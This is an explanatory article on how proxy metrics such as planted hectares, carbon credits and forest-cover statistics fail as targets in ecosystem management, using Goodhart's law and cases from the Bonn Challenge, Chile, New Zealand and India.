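# Proxy metrics in ecosystem management: how carbon and biodiversity targets fail

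## How a measure that becomes a target can fail

Ecosystem managers steer forests, grasslands, wetlands and seas toward chosen goals, such as keeping native species alive or keeping carbon out of the atmosphere. Nobody can directly observe whether these goals are being met across a whole country, or often even across one forest. Governments, companies and conservation bodies therefore use proxies, which are numbers that stand in for the goals, such as hectares planted, tonnes of carbon stored, hectares inside a park boundary or species on a list. When money, legal permission or reputation depends on a proxy, people start trying to improve the number, and it can improve while the ecosystem gets worse. This tendency is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975.

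The law also interests AI researchers. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) point out that most current AI methods optimise a metric, and do so very efficiently. An AI program that managed a wetland by its score would face the same difficulty as a ministry doing so.

### Why ecosystems need proxies

Carbon is the easier case. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the concentration of greenhouse gases wherever it enters the air, and a tonne that a forest takes up counts equally wherever the forest is. People can therefore add, subtract and trade carbon in a common unit. A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, that someone has avoided emitting or has removed from the air. A buyer who uses a credit to compensate for their own emissions is using it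 as a carbon offset.

Biodiversity has no single unit of measurement. The Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which countries adopted in 2022 under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, defines it as the diversity of genes, species and ecosystems, together with the processes that sustain it. Location also matters, as Jetz, Balfour and colleagues argue in *Global biodiversity measurement to meet scale-dependent needs and opportunities*. They distinguish a site's local significance from its global significance. Local significance is what the site's species do for the surrounding land and people, such as pollination, and a neighbouring site can often supply much of the same. Global significance is how much of the world's stock of a species or ecosystem type the site holds, and a neighbouring site can't make up for its loss because extinction is permanent.

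For a single species, the global part is a simple ratio of how well the site suits the species to the sum of that figure over every site in the world. If a frog lives in only four equally suitable one-kilometre squares and a fox lives in 400,000, each frog square carries a quarter of the frog's global value and each fox square carries 1/400,000 of the fox's. One frog square therefore counts for as much as 100,000 fox squares under this ratio, whereas a register of protected hectares gives a frog square and a fox square the same weight.

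Jetz and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio works only if somebody has surveyed the whole range. If surveyors have found the frog in only two of the four squares where it lives, each of those two appears to hold half of the frog's value, and the other two appear to hold none. Even a carefully built biodiversity measure therefore depends partly on where people have looked.

Once data are in a table, it is easy to forget that a proxy differs from the thing it stands for. Thomas and Uminsky describe researchers who searched health records for signs that predict a stroke. Accidental injuries and colonoscopies were among the best predictors, which makes no medical sense. The records identified stroke patients only if they had gone to a doctor, been tested and received a billing code for stroke, and people who see doctors frequently have more conditions and procedures of all kinds on record.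 A list of recorded species can mislead in the same way, by reflecting how much effort the recorders made.

### Goal, proxy, target and counterfactual

Suppose a privately owned forest of 1,000 hectares holds carbon equivalent to 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare. The goal, meaning what people want from the ecosystem, is to keep this carbon out of the air. Nobody can weigh a standing forest, so surveyors measure the trunks on sample plots and estimate the tonnes from those. This estimate is the proxy. As long as nothing depends on it, the owner has no reason to care whether it is high or low. Then a government programme offers the owner one carbon credit for each tonne that the forest still holds in ten years and would otherwise have lost. The offer turns the proxy into a target, which is a proxy that somebody has tied to a reward, a penalty or official success.

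Most of the difficulty lies in the words "would otherwise have lost". Suppose the owner would have felled 100 hectares over the ten years without the programme, but fells none with it. The world without the programme is the counterfactual, and the impact is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual. Assuming for simplicity that felling releases all the carbon, the impact here is 100 hectares times 500 tonnes per hectare, or 50,000 tonnes.

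But nobody can measure the counterfactual, because it never happens, so the programme has to use an assumed or modelled figure, called the baseline. If the baseline assumes that the owner would have felled 300 hectares, the owner receives 150,000 credits for an impact of 50,000 tonnes. The surplus of 100,000 is over-crediting, which means issuing more credits than the real benefit justifies. The surplus credits fail the test of additionality, which requires that a credited benefit would not have occurred without the credit. Every tree measurement is accurate and the carbon is there, but most of it would have been there anyway.

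### From a remark about money to a general law

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to hold down inflation but could not control it directly, so they set targets for an intermediate quantity they thought they could control, the money supply. Goodhart describes what happened in *Goodhart's law* (reposted in 2018), a short history of the phrase. Each country tended to choose the monetary measure that had until then kept the steadiest relationship with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, partly because of the oil shock and the boom and bust in property. Goodhart found it remarkable that the breakdown looked most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

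Goodhart made his comment at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the proceedings the following year and identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first to refer to Goodhart's law. In his wording, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway joke, and by his own account it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

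The wording that most people now quote came two decades later, from other fields. In *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), a chapter on accounting and its effects on people, Hoskin stated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of her examples was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less well between students the more they and their universities come to expect it.

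In the 2000s, the government set a target for waiting times in English emergency departments. Thomas and Uminsky, drawing on an earlier study of the health service, describe how some hospitals cancelled planned operations to free staff for the emergency room, left patients waiting outside in queues of ambulances, or moved stretchers into hallways and counted them as beds. According to official figures, 90 percent of patients were seen within four hours, but when patients were surveyed, 69 percent said they had been.

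The popular wording of Goodhart's law leaves out two parts of the original. Goodhart wrote "tend to", and he was describing a relationship between two quantities, one of which somebody tries to use to control the other. Taken literally, the popular wording implies that every target fails, which is more than the evidence supports. The mathematics below shows that, under some conditions, pushing hard on a proxy keeps raising the goal. It is safer to say that a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target.

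Goodhart also observed, though people often leave this out, that an authority that has set a target wants to show it has met that target. Although it is supposed to guard the measure, the authority may adjust its own conduct to show success, or knowingly ignore manipulation by the party it regulates.

### Regressional failure

None of these wordings explains how the relationship breaks. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate four mechanisms. In their model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can see only a proxy metric M, and accepts any state of the system in which M is above some threshold. This selection alone can cause regressional and extremal failure. Causal failure requires the regulator to intervene in the system, and adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims.

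Regressional failure comes from plain measurement error:

M = G + error

Selecting for a high M selects for a high G, but also for a large error that inflates M. Suppose a conservation trust wants to buy a few marshes and ranks several hundred of them by a one-day bird survey. G is a marsh's true worth for breeding birds, in points above or below the average marsh. The survey score M is G plus an error caused by the weather, luck and the observer's hearing that day. If G and the error are independent, and each is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points, a marsh that scores 10 has an expected true worth of 5, because on average half of that score is error.

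The expected answer is 5, and one can see why without any algebra. The score is the sum of two quantities that have the same distribution and no influence on each other. Nothing about the figure 10 reveals which of them supplied it, so on average each supplied half. The general rule for independent normal quantities with mean zero is

expected G, given a score of m = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error))

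where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. With equal variances the fraction is one half. A more careful survey, whose error had only a quarter of the variance of the goal, would bring it up to 0.8, and a score of 10 would then stand for 8. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove a related result for the whole group of cases above a very high threshold. They assume that the goal varies more than the error does, and for independent errors they arrive at the same fraction.

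The trust should still buy the highest-scoring marshes, because expected worth rises with the score, though only half as fast. A marsh that scores 20 has an expected worth of 10, and one that scores 10 has an expected worth of 5. If the trust tells its donors that the marshes scoring 10 are worth 10 points each, it overstates their expected worth by a factor of two, even though nobody has cheated. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls this being predictably disappointed.

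Majka and El-Mhamdi show that among the cases above the threshold, the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises. The highest-scoring marshes are good marshes, but their order on the list becomes a weaker guide to their quality. These results assume a bell curve, in which huge errors are very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that when huge errors are common enough, proxy and goal can even move in opposite directions among the top scores.

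*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online critique, doubts that a noisy survey belongs under Goodhart's law, because the original remark seems to concern something else. The objection has some merit, since survey error can occur without anyone putting pressure on the measure. But the central banks had each picked the steadiest-looking of several relationships, and when relationships are noisy, the one that looks steadiest will usually look less steady afterwards. Part of what Goodhart saw in 1975 may have been this regressional effect.

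### Extremal failure

A proxy can fail when managers look for scores above the range in which it was tested. Suppose ecologists survey woods with between 10 and 80 cubic metres of dead wood per hectare and find that those with more dead wood have more species of beetle. An agency that wants to protect beetles then ranks every wood in the country by dead wood. The top-ranked wood has 400 cubic metres per hectare because a fire killed all its trees the summer before. It has no shade, and most of the beetles that the ecologists counted could not live there. The agency has not altered the wood, but by looking for the highest score it has found a wood unlike those the ecologists surveyed.

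One can write the switch, after Manheim and Garrabrant, as a relationship that changes at some value a of the proxy:

G = M + x, while M is at or below a

G = M + y, once M is above a

For the beetles, y is far lower than x. This version is a change of regime, in which a different process governs the extreme cases. A faulty instrument can also produce a change of regime, such as a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was designed for. In another version, the same relationship holds everywhere, but the analysts have simplified it too much. For example, a straight line may fit the early part of a curve very well but fit badly where the curve bends.

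Regressional failure causes a steady shortfall at any level of selection, which a manager can learn to expect, but extremal failure can come without warning. If the agency had stopped at woods with 70 cubic metres, the proxy would have worked well every time, and that record would have seemed a good reason to seek higher volumes.

### Causal failure

Causal failure begins when the manager stops choosing among sites and starts acting on them. Suppose that otters settle where a river is clean and full of fish, so that a count of otters is a fair proxy for the state of the river:

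healthy river → otters → otter count

A river authority that must raise its count breeds otters in captivity and lets them go:

released otters → otter count

healthy river (no longer connected to the count)

Adding otters raises the count but doesn't improve the river, and may even make it slightly worse because the new otters need food. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an intervention on an intermediary, because the otters are an intermediate step between the goal and the measurement. If the authority had instead written a larger figure in its ledger, they would call it metric manipulation. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the same mistake with a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain.

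If the authority had only been choosing which rivers to protect, the same count would have done no harm, because the rivers with many otters would have been sensible picks. One test for causal failure is therefore whether the problem disappears when people look for high values of the proxy instead of producing them.

Intervention can also help the goal while making the proxy useless. Suppose light grazing favours both orchids, which are easy to count, and voles, which the manager wants. If the manager applies the same light grazing to every meadow, the voles may well do better. But orchid and vole numbers rose and fell together from one meadow to the next because grazing differed, and now it doesn't. A meadow with many orchids is no more likely than its neighbour to have many voles, and a manager who keeps trying to increase orchids has no reason to expect more voles as a result.

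Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the effect can occur even when people understand the system correctly at the start. A windmill builder may begin with a perfect map of wind speeds, but building enough windmills in one district slows the wind there and makes the map inaccurate.

### Adversarial failure

Suppose the marshes have owners, and the trust now allows for error in its scores, so for a marsh that scores 10 it offers a price that suits a marsh worth 5. The owners know their marshes' true worth from years of living beside them. Those whose marshes are worth more than 5 refuse the offer, and those whose marshes are worth less accept it. With the same distributions as before, the marshes the trust gets have an expected worth of about 2.2. If it lowers its price to match, the owners of the better remaining marshes will drop out in turn. This happens without anyone falsifying a survey,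 because the owners know how far each score is off and the trust does not.

In this example the owners' aims were their own from the beginning. Manheim and Garrabrant treat separately the case in which the regulator changes those aims by paying for the proxy. They write the change as a sum:

owner's new goal = owner's old goal + regulator's proxy

The owner still has the old goal and looks for the cheapest way to serve both. Suppose the trust stops buying land and instead pays farmers for each hectare under standing water on inspection day in April. A farmer who wants both the payment and a summer crop floods the field in March and drains it in May. Wading birds that settled on the wet ground in April now have nests on a dry field that a tractor is about to cross. The birds would have done better if the field had never looked like a marsh, so the payment has raised the proxy while setting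 back the trust's goal.

The critique that cast doubt on regressional failure also argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category. This seems right, since Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that other parties do damage through the mechanisms already described. For example, the farmer with the sluice gate intervenes on the proxy, which is causal failure, and the owners who sell only their overrated marshes make a regressional failure worse. "Adversarial" describes who is acting on the measure, so a single case can be adversarial and also belong to another category. The label is still worth keeping because, unlike random error, a party that studies the rule will keep finding new weaknesses after the regulator fixes the old ones.

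In the simple regressional case, raising the proxy still produces more of the goal, though less than the rise in the proxy would suggest. In causal, extremal and adversarial failure, pushing the proxy harder can leave the goal unchanged or reduce it. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that, roughly, regressional failure appears first as optimisation grows stronger, then causal, then extremal, then adversarial. If that is right, a pilot scheme with small payments and a few willing landowners is a poor test of a proxy, since it may end before there is enough pressure to cause the worse kinds of failure.

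### Three questions to ask of a proxy

Classifying a failure by mechanism is mostly a task for after the damage is known. Someone judging a proxy in advance can learn a fair amount from three simpler questions.

A measure can fail as a target because of what it omits. The number of protected hectares doesn't show whether the frog they are meant to protect lives there, and a water inspection in April doesn't show the water's condition in May. Such omissions do little harm when nobody is under pressure to meet a target, since what is omitted may still change along with what is measured. Under that pressure, whatever the measure omits becomes the easiest thing to sacrifice.

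An assessment of a proxy metric should identify who can change the metric without achieving the goal, and how. The farmer can use a sluice gate, and the river authority can use a hatchery. Goodhart's evidence suggests that the list should include the body that publishes the figure, if that body also needs to show success.

Forest carbon projects earn credits against a baseline, which is an estimate of how much forest the owner would otherwise have felled. Surveyors can return to a forest and measure the trunks again, but nobody can observe what the owner would have done without the credits. Even honest fieldwork can therefore leave a wrong baseline undetected. The baseline deserves the closest scrutiny where the party that proposes it also receives the credits.

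## Tree-planting pledges and plantations counted as restoration

Governments usually report forest restoration in hectares pledged, planted or "under restoration". The main goals of restoration are long-term carbon storage and habitat for native species, but area measures neither. A hectare of eucalyptus that a paper company fells every ten years counts the same as a hectare of rainforest growing back on abandoned pasture.

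### What the Bonn Challenge counts

The best-known pledges are part of the Bonn Challenge, which the German government and the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) launched in 2011. It aims to bring 150 million hectares of degraded and deforested land into restoration by 2020 and 350 million, an area slightly larger than India, by 2030. Pledges are voluntary, so those who make large ones gain mostly in reputation.

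Plantations can count as restoration under the Bonn Challenge because it aims to restore whole landscapes, which have to supply timber and food as well as support wildlife. The Challenge's *About FLR* (forest landscape restoration) page lists managed plantations alongside wildlife reserves, regenerated forests and farming. The Forest Declaration Assessment (2017), a review of progress on international forest promises, also notes that pledges include planted forests. Counting them is somewhat reasonable, since a woodlot that supplies a village with fuel may reduce pressure on the forest nearby.

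Lewis, Wheeler and Mitchard (2019) examined countries' plans in *Restoring natural forests is the best way to remove atmospheric carbon*. They reported in The Conversation that 43 tropical and subtropical countries had pledged 292 million hectares under the Bonn Challenge and other national schemes. Twenty-four of these countries, which held two thirds of the pledged area, had said how they would use the land. They had assigned 45 percent of it to plantations, 34 percent to the regeneration of natural forest and 21 percent to agroforestry, which mixes trees with crops. If the same share went to plantations across the Bonn Challenge's full target of 350 million hectares, the area of plantations in the tropics and subtropics would roughly triple, to 327 million hectares.

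Fagan and Zahawi found that countries with more existing forest and plantation tended to pledge more land. That fits the suspicion that some pledges cover work forestry ministries already planned to do, though country size could also explain the pattern.

### Why the pledged mix stores so little carbon

For each country, Lewis and his co-authors estimated how much carbon the land already held, then used published growth figures to work out the change between 2015 and 2100. On average, natural forest gained 120 tonnes of carbon per hectare, agroforestry 19 and plantations 3. (These are tonnes of carbon, each equal to about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide.) Anyone can roughly reproduce the headline results from those three figures. If all 350 million hectares became natural forest, they would take up 350 million × 120, or 42 billion tonnes. The pledged mix gives

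0.34 × 120 + 0.21 × 19 + 0.45 × 3 ≈ 46 tonnes per hectare

which comes to about 16 billion tonnes over the same area. Natural forest supplies 41 of the 46 tonnes, and plantations, on nearly half the land, supply little more than one. Planting the whole area with plantations would store only 1.1 billion tonnes.

Harvesting explains most of the gap. Fast-growing plantation trees can take up as much as 5 tonnes of carbon per hectare per year, but owners typically fell them every 10 to 20 years. Most of the wood becomes paper and chipboard, which soon decompose, as does the waste left on the ground. If a hectare gains 5 tonnes a year and the owner fells the trees every ten years, the carbon they hold rises from zero to 50 tonnes in each cycle and averages 25 tonnes. If the owner cleared scrub holding 20 tonnes to plant them, the lasting gain is 5 tonnes, however many times the trees regrow. A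 natural tropical forest can keep accumulating carbon for decades and may reach the level of a mature forest in about 70 years.

An inspector who visits the plantation in its ninth year will see tall, healthy trees and 45 tonnes of carbon, and may well think it is doing better than the patchy regrowth next door. A target with a 2030 deadline therefore tends to favour the land use that looks best early on.

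The figure of 42 billion tonnes generously assumes that nobody clears the new natural forest before 2100. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that its protection is not guaranteed. They calculate that if countries followed their current plans but converted the regenerated forest to bioenergy crops after 2050, the gain by 2100 would shrink to 3 billion tonnes. Their growth rates are medians from the literature, and they had no detailed plans for a third of the pledged area. The exact ratio of carbon stored in natural forest to carbon stored in plantations is therefore uncertain. It is much less uncertain that natural forest stores more, at least when compared with plantations on short cycles.

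### What countries have reported since

IUCN disputed the idea that plantations dominate. Dave, Saint-Laurent and colleagues (2019), in *Second Bonn Challenge progress report*, examined work already under way in Brazil, El Salvador, Rwanda, the United States and the Mexican state of Quintana Roo. Commercial plantations made up only 2.2 percent of the activity there, while the management of degraded forests made up about half and natural regeneration 36 percent. But the two sets of figures could both be right, because the report covers what five jurisdictions had done by 2018, whereas Lewis and his co-authors classified what 24 countries intended to do.

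Brazil reported 9.4 million hectares of natural regeneration in the Amazon, counting land that satellite maps showed under secondary vegetation continuously from 2008 to 2014. This regrowth may be excellent for wildlife, and Dave and colleagues link it to an earlier government plan against deforestation, but Brazil's national pledge can't have caused it because Brazil didn't make the pledge until 2017. Costa Rica reported 3 million hectares against a pledge of 1 million, and more than 98 percent of that was agroforestry. Dave and colleagues also concede that "under restoration" needs a clearer meaning, because it might refer to land just planted with seedlings or to a mature restored area.

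Pledges have continued to grow. IUCN (2025) put them at over 210 million hectares in November 2025, and by late 2026 the Bonn Challenge website showed 257 million hectares from 75 countries. It is harder to say how much restoration is happening, because the answer depends on what one counts:

| Count published in 2026 | Million hectares |
|---|---|
| All ecosystems under restoration, according to a UN report | 252 |
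| Land under restoration, rehabilitation or improved management, according to IUCN | 124.3 |
| Forest under active restoration, according to the Forest Declaration Assessment | 11.8 |

The first figure comes from Down To Earth's *Only a quarter of global ecosystem restoration commitments implemented, UN report finds* (2026), the second from Stone's *COP17*, and the third from Asianet Newsable's *Global Forest Loss Slows Sharply, Yet World Remains Far Behind 2030 Pledge* (2026). The largest is more than twenty times the smallest. China accounts for 127.4 million hectares of the UN total. According to the UN report, land documented as under restoration has not necessarily recovered.

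That warning is easily lost. The Hindustan Times headline *India restored 21.76 mn hectares of land between 2011-2020* makes a stronger claim than the government report it covers, which counted land brought under restoration "efforts". Mongabay India's commentary *Rethinking forest restoration beyond tree cover* (2026) points out that India's dry forest region gained 2.1 million hectares of tree cover between 2014 and 2024 but also had substantial deforestation, much of it on government-managed land. The commentary calls for officials to track native forests, plantations and grasslands separately.

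### Chile's planting subsidy

None of these totals measures the effect of a planting policy, since some owners would have planted anyway. Chile is one of the few cases where researchers have tried to estimate what would have happened without the policy. From 1974 to 2012, Decree Law 701 paid 75 percent of the cost of planting trees and part of the cost of managing them. The law restricted subsidies on land that already had forest, but the state enforced this poorly. Some owners got around the restriction by temporarily converting native forest to another use, such as farming, before planting.

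UC Santa Barbara's *Forgetting the Forest for the Trees* describes a study led by Robert Heilmayr, an environmental scientist at the university, that compared three versions of this history: the subsidy as the state paid it, no subsidy, and a subsidy with a fully enforced ban on replacing native forest. The team laid a grid of points one kilometre apart over central and southern Chile and used satellite maps to record whether each was native forest, plantation, shrub or farmland in 1986, 2001 and 2011. They used the changes to estimate how owners respond to profit, for example how much more likely a pasture is to become a plantation when timber is more profitable. They then simulated the 25 years 1,000 times under each version. The average changes between 1986 and 2011 were as follows.

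| | Subsidy as paid | No subsidy | Ban enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plantation (hectares) | +1,266,000 | +1,225,000 | +1,254,000 |
| Native forest (hectares) | −260,000 | −248,000 | −249,000 |
| Carbon in vegetation above ground (tonnes) | +9.40 million | +9.44 million | +10.02 million |

The difference between the first two columns is the subsidy's estimated effect. The subsidy added about 42,000 hectares of plantation and removed about 12,000 hectares of native forest, so the total area under trees rose by about 29,000 hectares. Carbon fell by an estimated 46,000 tonnes, plus or minus 87,000, so the effect can't be distinguished from zero.

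Carbon failed to rise with tree cover because native forest and plantations hold such different amounts. In the wet south, native rainforest in the Los Ríos region holds 146 tonnes of carbon per hectare above ground, while nearby plantations average 37 over their harvest cycle. In some drier central regions, however, intensively managed plantations hold more carbon than native woodland.

To estimate the effect on biodiversity, the team pooled field studies that had compared neighbouring habitats. Native forest sites typically had 14 to 41 percent more plant species than comparable plantations. Averaged across the landscape, species richness fell slightly further with the subsidy than without it, and the team attributed just under 4 percent of Chile's biodiversity decline from habitat loss in those years to the subsidy. The subsidy also had little effect on planting. The state paid for 912,000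 hectares of plantation, at about 447 US dollars each, but only about 3 percent of the plantation expansion depended on the money. The team estimated that each additional hectare cost thirty times the payment. Measuring success by the number of subsidised hectares would therefore have greatly overstated the subsidy's impact, even if every tree had been planted.

In the model runs where the ban was enforced, the subsidy increased carbon by 573,000 tonnes compared with no subsidy, and the harm to biodiversity shrank by nearly four fifths. Restricting which land qualified therefore did more good than additional planting.

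These results come from a model that begins in 1986, after owners had already replaced a good deal of native forest, and leaves out carbon in soil and wood products. The model also assumes that owners respond to a subsidy as they would to any other increase in profit of the same size.

### Pine and carbon credits in New Zealand

A carbon price rewards tonnes of carbon stored instead of hectares planted, which should remove part of the problem. New Zealand's emissions trading scheme, which began in 2008, requires large emitters to hand in one unit for each tonne of greenhouse gas they emit. Landowners who establish forest on land that was not forest at the end of 1989 can earn units to sell. Radiata pine, a Californian conifer, grows much faster than most native trees, so it earns units sooner. When the price of a unit rose from around 25 New Zealand dollars in early 2020 to more than 80 in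 2022, sheep and beef farms became attractive to investors who wanted to plant pine.

The scheme accounts for harvesting better than a count of hectares can. For newly registered forests that the owner intends to fell, it now pays only up to the average amount of carbon the land will hold over repeated harvests, which a radiata stand reaches at about 16 years. The owner of the example stand that climbs to 50 tonnes and drops back would earn units for 25. An owner who agrees not to clear-fell for at least 50 years can keep earning as the trees grow. But the scheme pays the same for a tonne of carbon in pine as in native forest, so it favours the faster-growing pine regardless of how much wildlife each forest supports.

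In December 2024 the government announced limits on converting farms to forest and put them into law the following year. On better farmland, owners can generally register new exotic forest on no more than a quarter of a farm. On land one grade lower, they can exceed that quarter only within a national cap of 15,000 hectares a year. The limits mainly protect farming and don't cover the poorest and steepest land.

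### Can plantations help natural forest?

Chile's subsidy seems to have led landowners to convert about 13,000 more hectares of native forest to plantation than they would have without it. Foresters often argue that plantations spare natural forest, because people who can buy planted timber don't need to log wild timber. Heilmayr's team held timber prices fixed, so their model left out any forest that cheaper timber might have saved. They expected this effect to be small because Chile is a minor seller in a world market, but for the same reason any forest spared could be in another country. The foresters' argument is most convincing where owners plant on land cleared long ago and the law protects the remaining natural forest.

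Long-lived wood products might also improve the poor carbon figures. A roof beam can store carbon for a century, longer than paper can. Lewis and his co-authors accept that plantations could store more carbon with longer-lived products, less frequent harvests or different species, but they expect these changes to reduce profits. An owner rewarded by the hectare has no reason to make them.

Plantations can also shelter native seedlings by shading out grass that would otherwise smother them. This produces a forest only if there is a source of native seed nearby and nobody clears the stand a decade later. Some owners in New Zealand hope to turn permanent pine forest into native forest this way, but it would take many decades, and they receive units for the carbon whether or not the native trees grow.

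The argument from income is harder to dismiss. Plantations support local economies, and Fagan and Zahawi found that less developed countries had pledged more land, so it would be odd to expect none of that land to earn income. Lewis and his co-authors agree that plantations are essential in many landscapes. They propose reaching 350 million hectares of new natural forest within a much larger total that also includes plantations and agroforestry, and they would stop calling monoculture plantations "forest restoration". It is doubtful that so much land is available, given the demand for food and fuel. But changing the name needs no extra land, and governments could still claim the income from plantations without counting them as restored forest.

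## How the definition of forest hides the loss of natural forest

Official statistics generally count a plantation as forest, whether or not the government calls it restored forest. The global figures use the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) definition, under which a country can fell natural forest, plant rubber trees in its place and report no deforestation.

### What counts as forest

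FAO's *SDG indicator metadata*, a technical note to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), defines forest as land of more than half a hectare with trees taller than 5 metres and a canopy covering more than 10 percent of the ground, where neither farming nor urban use predominates. Young trees qualify if they can reach that height and cover where they stand. Trees of any species count, whether planted or not.

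The last part, on land use, decides most of the hard cases.

| Land | Trees visible from above? | Forest under FAO's definition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber plantation | Yes | Yes | FAO lists rubberwood plantations as forest |
| Oil palm estate | Yes | No | Agricultural use |
| Clear-cut awaiting replanting | No | Yes, normally if trees should return within five years | Forestry use continues |
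| Wooded city park | Yes | No | Urban use |

A satellite map of tree cover would classify three of these four differently from FAO. FAO acknowledges that its forest area describes land use, while satellites mainly record land cover. Regrowth also takes several years to show up in satellite images, and canopy cover of 10 to 30 percent is hard to detect cheaply over large areas.

Counting forest by land use keeps routine harvesting from being recorded as deforestation. Foresters who fell and replant a hundredth of their forest each year have not reduced the forest, but a map of tree cover would show a new gap every year. However, counting by use also misses the loss of natural forest when a plantation that counts as forest replaces it. If a company clears 1,000 hectares of rainforest and plants oil palm, the country should report 1,000 hectares of deforestation. If the company plants rubber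 instead, the country should report none, although a rubber plantation also supports little wildlife. The Chilean owners who replaced native forest directly with timber plantations would not have added to reported deforestation either.

### Net loss, gross loss and natural forest

FAO publishes its Global Forest Resources Assessment every five years, using figures that countries supply. According to UN-REDD's *Global deforestation slows, but forests remain under pressure, FAO report shows* (2025), the latest edition puts deforestation at 10.9 million hectares a year between 2015 and 2025. Forest expanded onto other land by 6.78 million hectares a year over the same period, so the net loss was 4.12 million hectares a year. Dwyer (2025), in *UN report*, a summary for the website Carbon Brief, also gives the deforestation figure for 2000–2015. The two missing values in the table below are calculated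 by subtraction.

| Million hectares a year | 1990–2000 | 2000–2015 | 2015–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deforestation | 17.6 | 13.6 | 10.9 |
| Forest expansion | about 6.9 | 9.88 | 6.78 |
| Net loss | 10.7 | about 3.7 | 4.12 |

Net forest loss has more than halved since the 1990s, but it was slightly higher in the last decade than in the 15 years before, even though deforestation fell throughout. It rose because forest expansion slowed by more than deforestation did. The net figure therefore doesn't reliably show whether people are clearing forest faster or slower. In that figure, a hectare of seedlings also fully offsets the loss of a hectare of old forest.

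Measuring gross deforestation instead solves only part of the problem, because it leaves out natural forest that owners have replaced with planted forest. Between 1990 and 2025, countries lost 489 million hectares to deforestation and gained roughly 285 million through expansion, a net loss of about 204 million. But naturally regenerating forest, FAO's term for natural forest, shrank by 324 million hectares. Planted forest grew by the difference, 120 million hectares, and now covers 312 million. The net change in forest area therefore leaves out more than a third of the decline in natural forest.

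Total forest carbon does not show the loss of natural forest any more clearly. Dwyer reports that the world's forests held 716 billion tonnes of carbon in 1990, 706 billion in 2000 and 714 billion in 2025, and that growth in Asia and Europe accounted for most of the recovery.

Some of the growth in planted forest may be good habitat, because it includes stands planted for restoration, which FAO does not class as plantations. But the net fall of 324 million hectares in natural forest understates the clearing of old forest, because young regrowth on abandoned farmland offsets part of it. The decline has slowed. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye ranks among top nations increasing forest coverage* gives a net loss of natural forest of 13.8 million hectares a year in the 1990s, and the totals imply an average of about 7.4 million a year over the following 25 years. That is still nearly twice the average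 net loss of all forest over the same 25 years.

### India's forest cover

India's national statistics don't apply a land-use test. Since 2001 the Forest Survey of India, a government agency, has counted as forest all land of more than one hectare with at least 10 percent canopy, whatever its use or legal status. Scroll.in's *India moves up to ninth place globally in total forest area* notes that this includes orchards, bamboo and palm plantations. It would also include a city park that met the size and canopy thresholds.

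Kodagu, a coffee-growing district in the southern state of Karnataka, shows the effect. Lele (2025) points out in *India’s forest surveys conceal a deep institutional failure* that the Survey has reported forest cover of 78 to 81 percent there for 20 years. Official land statistics put more than 25 percent of the district under coffee and another 36 percent under other farming, which leaves less than 40 percent for forest. Lele acknowledges that the coffee, which grows under shade trees, supports a moderate range of wildlife and protects soil and water, but it isn't the forest that people imagine when they read the Survey's figure.

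When Lele asked about this, the Survey replied that it could not separate coffee from forest with enough certainty, so it had merged them. That is a real technical problem, but merging them guarantees that coffee is counted as forest. The Survey's coarser maps from the 1990s had shown coffee separately, and it has since mapped rubber plantations in the state of Tripura.

Without an official figure for native forest, outsiders have had to estimate it by subtracting plantations from total forest cover. In 2010 Puyravaud, Davidar and Laurance, in *Cryptic destruction of India's native forests*, responded to an announcement that India's forest cover had grown by nearly 5 percent in a decade. They estimated that plantations had been expanding by about 1.54 million hectares a year since the early 1990s. Total forest cover was roughly 70 million hectares, so 5 percent growth over ten years is only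 about 0.35 million hectares a year. If plantations were adding 1.54 million hectares a year, the rest of the forest must have been shrinking by about 1.2 million. Their own estimate was that native forest was declining by 1.5 to 2.7 percent a year, which would remove 14 to 24 percent of it in a decade.

This result depends on the accuracy of the plantation figure. If seedlings died, or if foresters planted on land that already had trees, those hectares added nothing to the satellite total, and subtracting them exaggerates the native loss. Puyravaud and his co-authors stress how imprecise their estimate is, which they attribute to a shortage of data. Later estimates vary widely. Global Forest Watch's *What's Happening In India's Forests?* (2020) gives 39.1 million hectares of natural forest from its global satellite data, while an analysis of vegetation maps by WRI India, a research organisation,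 gives about 65 million hectares of "natural and naturalized" forest. Global Forest Watch tuned its method to humid tropical forest and says it can underestimate dry forest. The two estimates differ by 26 million hectares, which is too much to confirm or rule out a change of 2 percent a year.

Govindarajulu, Foster and colleagues (2026) instead measured change directly in *Contrasting patterns of deforestation and reforestation in India’s tropical dry woodlands*. They mapped dry woodland across India from 2014 to 2024, in squares 30 metres wide, and compared government-administered land with the rest. The 2.1 million hectare gain in the previous section comes from their study. Subtracting their published figures gives the full breakdown.

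| Million hectares, 2014–2024 | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Government-administered land | about 1.32 | 0.17 |
| Other land | 0.78 | about 0.12 |
| Total | 2.10 | 0.29 |

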